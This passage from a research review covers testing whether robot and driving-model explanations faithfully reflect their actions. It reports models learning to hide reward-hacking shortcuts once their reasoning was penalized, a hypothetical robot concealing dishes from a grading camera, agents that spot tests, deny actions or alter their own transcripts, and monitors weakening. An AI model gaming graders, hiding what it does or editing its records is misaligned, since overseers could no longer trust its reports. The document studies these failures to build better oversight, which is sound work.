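Foutter and colleagues therefore reward consistency directly. Their critic, Pinocchio, is a small vision-language model with four billion parameters. It gives the probability that the two parts of each link are consistent, for the five links described earlier, which run from the image through the scene description, justification and stated maneuver to the path.

To train it, they collected 40,000 accounts in four equal groups:

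- accounts that Gemini had written for recordings of human driving;
- accounts from the driving model itself;
- accounts with one part swapped for the same part of another account;
- accounts in which Gemini had deliberately planted one contradiction.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then labeled every link in every account as consistent or inconsistent. On 250 held-out examples, the critic had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases) of 0.87. It was best at judging whether the maneuver followed from the justification (0.94) and worst at judging whether the justification followed from the scene (0.78).

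The reward adds the logarithms of the five probabilities:

r = Σ log Pₑ(consistent)

If all five probabilities are 0.9, the reward is −0.53. If the probability for one link drops to 0.01, the reward falls to −5.03. Training adds this reward to the negative of the average path error in meters, with equal weight, plus a term for correct formatting. The drop therefore lowers the total reward as much as an extra 4.5 meters of average path error would.

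The model produces 16 responses for each of about 100,000 American driving scenes, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Foutter and colleagues also trained other versions from the same starting point with different rewards, and tested all the versions on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Gemini judged the consistency.

| Reward | Path error | All five links consistent | Scene fits image | Path fits maneuver | Path fits justification |
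|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| General language-model judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

The general judge scored each response from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. Training with it produced better scene descriptions than training with Pinocchio, probably because Pinocchio is weak at judging them. Training with Pinocchio matched the path to the words better, but its paths were about 16 centimeters less accurate than those of the version trained on paths alone. On American roads, its lead over the general judge in matching path to words was smaller, at 64.8% to 62.4%.

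Training on path accuracy alone, with no reward for the text, raised consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%, nearly half of the total improvement. This is presumably because a more accurate path more often looks like the maneuver that the text describes.

### Is the text more faithful after training?

Foutter and colleagues state that their score is a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness under the mediator definition. For example, ORION's text agreed well with its driving, but the meaning of the text did not control the driving.

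As with the painted hazards, Gemini scored a model whose critic had learned from Gemini's labels. If Gemini tends to miss a certain kind of contradiction, the critic learns to miss it too, the driving model learns to produce it without penalty, and Gemini misses it again in the final test. The version trained with the general judge didn't have this advantage, because that judge was a different model, from the Qwen family. Gemini and the critic missing the same contradictions could more easily explain a lead of 3.9 points than one of 18.

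This concern remains even though Gemini agreed fairly well with people, because the accounts people rated were from before the training. Training favors whatever the critic accepts, so mistakes that the critic misses can become common even if they were rare before. To check this, people would have to rate a new sample of accounts from the trained models, without knowing which model wrote each one.

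Gemini is instructed to pass a justification that is too vague to conflict with the path, which may create a loophole. A model can raise its score by replacing "brakes to a stop for the cyclist" with "proceeds with care near the cyclist", which fewer paths would contradict but which gives a passenger less information. Counting the checkable claims in each account before and after training would reveal this.

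Editing the model's text would test whether the words control the path, which the consistency score can't. The tester would replace "lane keeping" with "stop", and change the justification too, in both the version trained with Pinocchio and the version trained on path accuracy, then measure how much each path shortens. If the Pinocchio version responds more strongly, its training has given the words more control. If both respond equally, the training has mostly taught the model to describe its path better. The two versions started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same scenes, so they suit this comparison better than most pairs of published models. The related test with painted hazards showed no clear difference between them.

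Foutter and colleagues even trained a version with a reward based on replaced text. It measures how much more probable the model finds its own path *a* after its own text *z* than after five texts z̃ₖ that call for other maneuvers:

r = tanh(10 [p(a | o, z) − (1/5) Σ p(a | o, z̃ₖ)])

Here *p* is an average probability per waypoint. If *p* is 0.6 with the model's own text and 0.5 with the others, the reward is tanh(1), or 0.76. If the text doesn't change *p*, the reward is zero.

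This version reached 43.9% consistency, almost the same as training on path accuracy alone. That doesn't show the training failed, because the reward was for making the path depend on the text, while the score measured whether the two agreed. The text may have gained influence over the path without raising the score, and the only way to find out is to edit the text and see whether the path changes.

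A related reward favored text that made the model's own path more probable than it was without text. With this reward, consistency ended at 25.0%, below the starting point, possibly because text can make a path more predictable without describing it. ORION's path responded even to a meaningless repeated word.

### Penalizing what the model writes

Rewards that judge only the text carry a different risk, and the clearest evidence of it comes from language models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

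*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The text had become misleading. By a rough calculation, silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, while a monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a drop of more than half. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end, of which 46 were silent.

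In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the decline, although it comes from two runs. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The same thing could happen to a robot. Suppose a kitchen robot learns to tidy the counter by pushing dishes behind the toaster, where the grading camera can't see them, and at first it writes that it is doing so. If the grader penalizes that sentence, the robot can avoid the penalty by putting the dishes away properly, but it takes much less learning to keep hiding them and write "clearing the counter" instead.

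### Rewarding a match between words and action

Results from Alpamayo 1.5 seem to suggest the opposite. It follows edited text more closely than Alpamayo-R1 does, possibly because its training rewarded a match between text and action. This evidence is weaker than Google's because the two Alpamayo models also differ in other ways, while Google's evidence included a comparable run without the pressure.

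The two results are compatible because Google's penalty depended on what the text said, while a reward for matching depends on whether the text fits the action. The model could avoid Google's penalty by changing its words without changing its behavior. If the kitchen robot writes "putting the dishes in the cupboard" but pushes them behind the toaster, it loses the reward for matching. If it writes that it is hiding them, it keeps the reward. As long as the grader can see the dishes, this reward gives the robot no reason to conceal what it does.

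Developers often mix the two. According to Foutter and colleagues, the Alpamayo training combined consistency checks with a judge that compared the model's reasoning with an expert's. That judge favors text that sounds like the expert's, regardless of what caused the action.

Pinocchio is also mixed. Three of its links compare the words with the maneuver or the path, but the other two check whether the description fits the image and whether the justification follows from it. The car that braked for imaginary speed bumps and said so gave a faithful account, but Pinocchio should score it lower because the bumps aren't in the image. Training on that score might correct the car's perception, which would be ideal. It might instead teach the car to brake as before but write that it is "adjusting speed for the road". Either change would raise the score, but after the second, engineers could no longer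 tell from the car's account that it was seeing bumps that weren't there.

Even if the reward depends only on whether the text and path match, the model can earn it by changing the text to suit a path that the image has already determined. A developer could prevent this by having the model write one account, generate several paths from it, and receive the reward only for its choice of path. Some scenes would have to allow more than one path, such as one with an obstacle that a car could pass on either side, with the text sometimes calling for left and sometimes for right. Otherwise the model could match the text using the image alone.

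## Designing checks for more capable agents

Most of the checks described so far assume that the agent reasons in words, that it doesn't recognize a test, that a person can judge its account, and that an episode is short enough to rerun. These assumptions mostly hold for today's robot arms and driving models, but less well for the newest language models. Robots that use such models as planners will probably have the same problem.

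### Which assumptions are weakening

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of intended misbehavior, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two signs that this opportunity is shrinking. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

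If a robot's backbone can choose a maneuver before it generates any text, editing the text will have little effect on the robot's action. A tester could still correctly conclude that the text didn't cause the action, but wouldn't learn what did.

An agent that recognizes a test may describe its actions more carefully than it would in normal use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text to look for suspicions the model didn't state. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the tool's output suggested that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations. A robot arm that has only learned to imitate demonstrations is unlikely to behave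 differently in a test. A household robot that uses a large language model as its planner might, and removing the kettle 40 times in one afternoon would make the test easy to recognize.

Human judgment is already a weak point. Foutter and colleagues' raters often disagreed about whether a short description fitted an image, and an account of a two-hour repair would be much harder to assess. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI assistant on many experiments on another model. If someone asked whether that model's written reasoning affects its answers, the assistant would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce the data to test it. People would still need grounds for trusting the assistant, but they could rely on it less if it proposed experiments with measurable results, such as which mug the arm picks up after a scene edit.

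### Reasoning without words

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, built a policy with no reasoning text to edit. They argue that words are too coarse for controlling movement, because one written step covers many separate movements and language is bad at conveying exact geometry. Their policy works as follows:

1. The network takes in the images and the instruction and produces a small set of vectors, or lists of numbers, one after another. Each can depend on the earlier ones.
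2. An encoder converts the vectors into codes. Training pushes the codes toward a standard bell-curve distribution, so that other copies of the network can use them.
3. A decoder turns the codes back into vectors, and the policy uses these to generate the movements.

During training, a second copy of the network has to predict the demonstrated movements from the same codes. Its weights are a running average of the first copy's. The penalty for its errors is

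L = E ‖v(o, x, aₜ, t; τ) − uₜ‖²

Here *o* is the observation, *x* the instruction and τ the decoded vectors. The network receives aₜ, the demonstrated movement with an amount of noise set by *t*. Its output *v* should match uₜ, the direction between the movement and the noise.

The paper calls this self-verification, but the check doesn't test faithfulness. The second copy also receives *o* and *x*, so it could predict well while making little use of the vectors, just as an action decoder can ignore reasoning text. The vectors do seem to improve performance. On a harder version of LIBERO, success with moved objects rose from 26.8% for π0.5 to 39.3%, and success on changed tasks rose from 24.8% to 37.1%. Both success rates fell when the researchers removed the vectors.

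Scene edits work on this policy as they do on any other. In place of a text edit, a tester can record the vectors from a run with one instruction and insert them into a run with a different instruction in the same scene. If the arm then reaches for the object named in the first instruction, the vectors carried the goal. Reinserting a run's own vectors should change nothing, and vectors from a repeat of that run make a good placebo.

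Wu, Matsushima and Ota's own evidence is weaker because they observed the vectors without swapping them. In one trial, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when someone threw them to the right. The vectors first matched those from runs with the socks on the left, then shifted toward those from runs with the socks on the right. In another trial, the vectors stayed nearly constant while a person threw irrelevant objects into view, and changed sharply when the green socks arrived. The vectors clearly track the socks, but they could do so even if the arm were using only the image to follow the socks.

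Suppose somebody builds a tool that describes these vectors in words, and it outputs "reaching for the green socks on the left". Before a tester treats this as the robot's reason, the description should pass three tests:

- It should be more accurate than a description by a model that receives only the images and the instruction. Otherwise the tool may be guessing from the scene.
- It should change when the tester swaps the vectors and leaves the image alone.
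- If the tester changes "left" to "right" and converts the new description back into vectors, the arm should go right. A paraphrase should have no such effect.

### Translating internal activity into sentences

A tool of this kind exists for language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. An *activation* is the list of numbers that represents a network's internal state at one point in its computation. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, produces an activation *ĥ* from that text alone. Training adjusts both copies to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

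The descriptions can still contain useful information. Anthropic gave a model a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, then had an automated auditor look for the motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% with other tools. This is good evidence because the researchers knew the right answer, though the auditor usually failed even with the tool. The tool also invents details. For example, it reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not.

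In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can be good enough to reconstruct a state without being true of it. They imagine a description with two parts. One lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The other gives the state's purpose, to make bad news gentler. If the first part is enough for the reconstruction, deleting the second leaves it just as accurate. Replacing the second part with a false claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the accuracy only as far as the new words shift the reconstructed numbers. Descriptions with the true explanation, the false one or none could therefore all be about equally accurate as reconstructions.

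Changing the state would separate them. If the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter. Šekrst and Geld recommend a way to run such a test using the tool itself:

1. Edit the part of the description that explains what the state does.
2. Reconstruct an activation from each version and subtract the original's from the edited one's.
3. If there is no difference, mark the explanation as unverified, because the reconstruction score doesn't support it.
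4. Otherwise, add the difference to the model's internal state and check whether its behavior changes as the edited explanation predicts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used this method on rhymes. At the end of a couplet's first line, the tool's description included a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's state. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" about half the time.

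This result supports the claim that the state influences the rhyme, but it doesn't fully confirm the original description. Adding "mouse" could work like an extra instruction even if the model had never planned on "rabbit". Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about another experiment, in which editing a description of which numbers earned a reward changed the model's answers. A tester should also remove "rabbit" without adding another word. If the model had planned on "rabbit", removing it should make that rhyme less likely, and removing an unrelated word should have less effect.

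Their critique is mostly an argument. The closest measurement comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. This fits the view that descriptions score higher when they are close to the right topic. The deleted claims were all about the text the model had read, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

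Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so if a robot made ten decisions a second, describing one activation per decision would take thousands of tokens a second. For now, it would suit samples of recorded runs better than live monitoring.

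### Changing a goal inside the network

Researchers can already change the internal states of VLAs and watch the robot respond. Many use a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few *features* from a large learned set. People label each feature by looking at when it is active. To steer the robot, they add a multiple of the feature's direction *v* to the activation *y*:

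y′ = y + αv

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) strengthened individual features in π0.5 in simulation. One feature was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. Strengthening it made the arm approach the object and hover over it without picking it up. Strengthening another, normally active while the arm carried something, made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

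The hovering feature could be used to test an account such as "I am lining up with the soup before I grasp it". If the account is accurate, the feature should be active when the robot writes the sentence, and weakening it should disturb the alignment. Most accounts will have no matching feature. Of 2,044 features in the steered layer, an automatic classifier labeled only 32 as general and the rest as tied to particular training episodes or scenes.

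Testing a robot's reason for choosing an object requires control over its goal. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) controlled the goal in simulation by changing the features of one word in π0.5 while leaving the written instruction unchanged. The instruction was to pick up the bowl on the stove. When they replaced the features for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet", the arm took the bowl from the cabinet in all 20 runs. Replacing the same number of random features never had this effect.

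With another type of autoencoder, the random edits used as a control redirected the arm in up to 17 of 20 runs in some scenes. These edits were often far larger than the change produced by actually changing a word. A placebo edit should therefore match the real edit in size, whether it is made inside a network or in an image.

The layer at which an edit is made also matters, because information spreads as it passes through the network. Editing the goal word worked up to layer 6 when the instruction distinguished objects by location, but only up to layer 2 when it named different objects. Changing the camera tokens and the whole instruction together worked up to layer 13. An edit at layer 11 may therefore have no effect only because it came too late.

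The same edit could give a robot that explains itself a known internal cause for its action. After the arm takes the bowl on the cabinet, the tester would ask why. The answer "I was looking for the bowl on the cabinet" would match the planted goal. An explainer that uses only the instruction might answer that the person asked for the bowl on the stove, or give a made-up reason, such as that the bowl on the cabinet was closer. Neither Swann and colleagues nor Perales Valdes and Garg asked their robots to explain their actions, so this test remains untried.

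Researchers can steer a robot by changing an internal state and still be wrong about what that state represents. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, copied internal states recorded during one task into a robot doing another. In simulation, π0.5 followed the copied task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, though two other models did so only a little more than half the time. On a physical arm, the method redirected the robot to the copied task in all 26 runs in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. But when the researchers moved the target block 10 to 15 centimeters, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 runs, where it grasped the wrong block or closed on nothing.

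Moving the block showed that the copied state held a location. The first experiment alone would have supported a natural but wrong label, "The robot wants this block." An account such as "I reached there because the block is there" would also have been unfaithful, because it attributes the reach to the block. Testers therefore need to edit the scene as well as the robot's internal states, to separate properties that usually occur together.

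Other work shows that steering physical robots is feasible. Häon, Stocking and colleagues changed properties such as speed on a real robot arm in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Grant and colleagues report that Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues changed which object a real arm chose in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

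### Long tasks and records the agent cannot change

Repeating a six-hour cleaning job 120 times, as in the blue mug example, would take a month. The reruns would also often differ from the original. If a job has 20 stages and each has a 5% chance of going differently the second time, 64% of reruns will differ in at least one stage (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The remedy is to rerun only the decision. The system saves everything available to the agent at that moment, including its notes from earlier in the day. If the robot says, "I skipped the bedroom because you told me this morning that the baby was asleep," the tester removes that message from the saved notes, leaves everything else alone and lets a copy of the agent decide again. As a placebo, the tester removes an unrelated message instead in a separate run. The test works only if the message's influence is confined to the notes. If the message had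 also changed the order in which the robot visited the rooms, the robot's position and battery level would still reflect it.

Long tasks also make people depend more on the agent's description of what happened. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied an action it had taken. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that agents had altered parts of some of their own transcripts. A log that the agent can edit is therefore just another account from the agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions and other available evidence as well as its outputs. For a household robot, that evidence could come from a door sensor, a fixed camera and the motor controllers, all writing to a machine the agent can't access.

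A *hash chain* makes later changes to such a record detectable. Each entry gets a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing entry 40 in the chain changes its code and every later code, so the final code no longer matches a copy kept elsewhere. The chain doesn't show whether an entry was false when it was written, so the sensors should write to it directly.

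Psychologists have used an independent record in a similar way. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many people then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers knew this only because they had recorded the original choice. A record can't replace a rerun, though. A door sensor can show that the bedroom door was closed, but not that the closed door made the robot turn back.

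### A proposed design

The following design is a proposal. It combines four practices that researchers have mostly tried separately.

**Testers should plant causes that the agent doesn't know about.** A planted cause gives the tester a known answer to compare with the robot's account, which ordinary episodes rarely do. Someone outside the development team should choose the causes and keep them out of any file the agent can read. The causes should look like ordinary events, such as a closed door or a mug in the wrong cupboard, and carry no risk of injury. The robot's owner should know that tests take place.

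**The team should draw edits at random from ordinary episodes.** Random selection prevents the team from choosing easy cases, and running the edits on saved decisions leaves the working robot undisturbed. Random selection also lets the team estimate an upper limit on the rate of unfaithful accounts. If *n* independent checks find none, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 checks. That limit covers only the kinds of unfaithfulness the edits can detect.

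**Developers should never use the checks as rewards.** A penalty on reasoning text can teach a model to leave things out, as Google's accidental training run showed. Choosing between models can have a milder version of this effect. If a team trains 20 versions and releases the one that scores best, the score will overstate how faithful that version is. The team can use one set of checks for development and save another for a single test before release.

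**A check should use several judges that fail in different ways.** If three judges each miss 20% of false accounts and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8%. But if half of each judge's misses are accounts that the other two also miss, all three will miss about 10%. Three language models trained on similar data could easily miss the same accounts, so one judge should be a program that reads only the movement data, and another should be a person. More judges also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of good accounts, again independently, about 14% of good accounts will get at least one flag. A flag should lead to a scene edit or a rerun before anyone rejects the account.

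| Part | Tried on robots | Tried only on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Planted causes | Love and colleagues scored explanations of planted faults. Perales Valdes and Garg planted internal goals in simulation, without explanations | Anthropic planted a hidden motive for an auditor to find |
| Random edits from ordinary work | Manalu and colleagues edited recorded driving scenes, but not as unannounced checks on a working robot | Anthropic compared signs of suspicion in tests and in real use |
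| Checks kept out of training | Foutter and colleagues' final judge had also labeled their critic's training data, so the separation was incomplete | Google compared runs with and without a penalty that depended on the reasoning |
| Several judges | Nguyen and colleagues had three language models vote on driving accounts | |

The design should also check whether the robot recognizes tests. The tester can plant the same causes in an announced laboratory test and, unannounced, during ordinary work. Suppose the robot names the right cause in 95 of 100 laboratory runs and 80 of 100 runs during ordinary work. The gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24. The robot may be recognizing the test, but the gap could also arise because a real home is messier than a laboratory. To separate these explanations, the tester can add household clutter to the laboratory and compare runs that differ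 only in whether the test is announced. If the robot's accounts are more accurate when it is, the robot is responding to the test, and the team should rely on the unannounced results.
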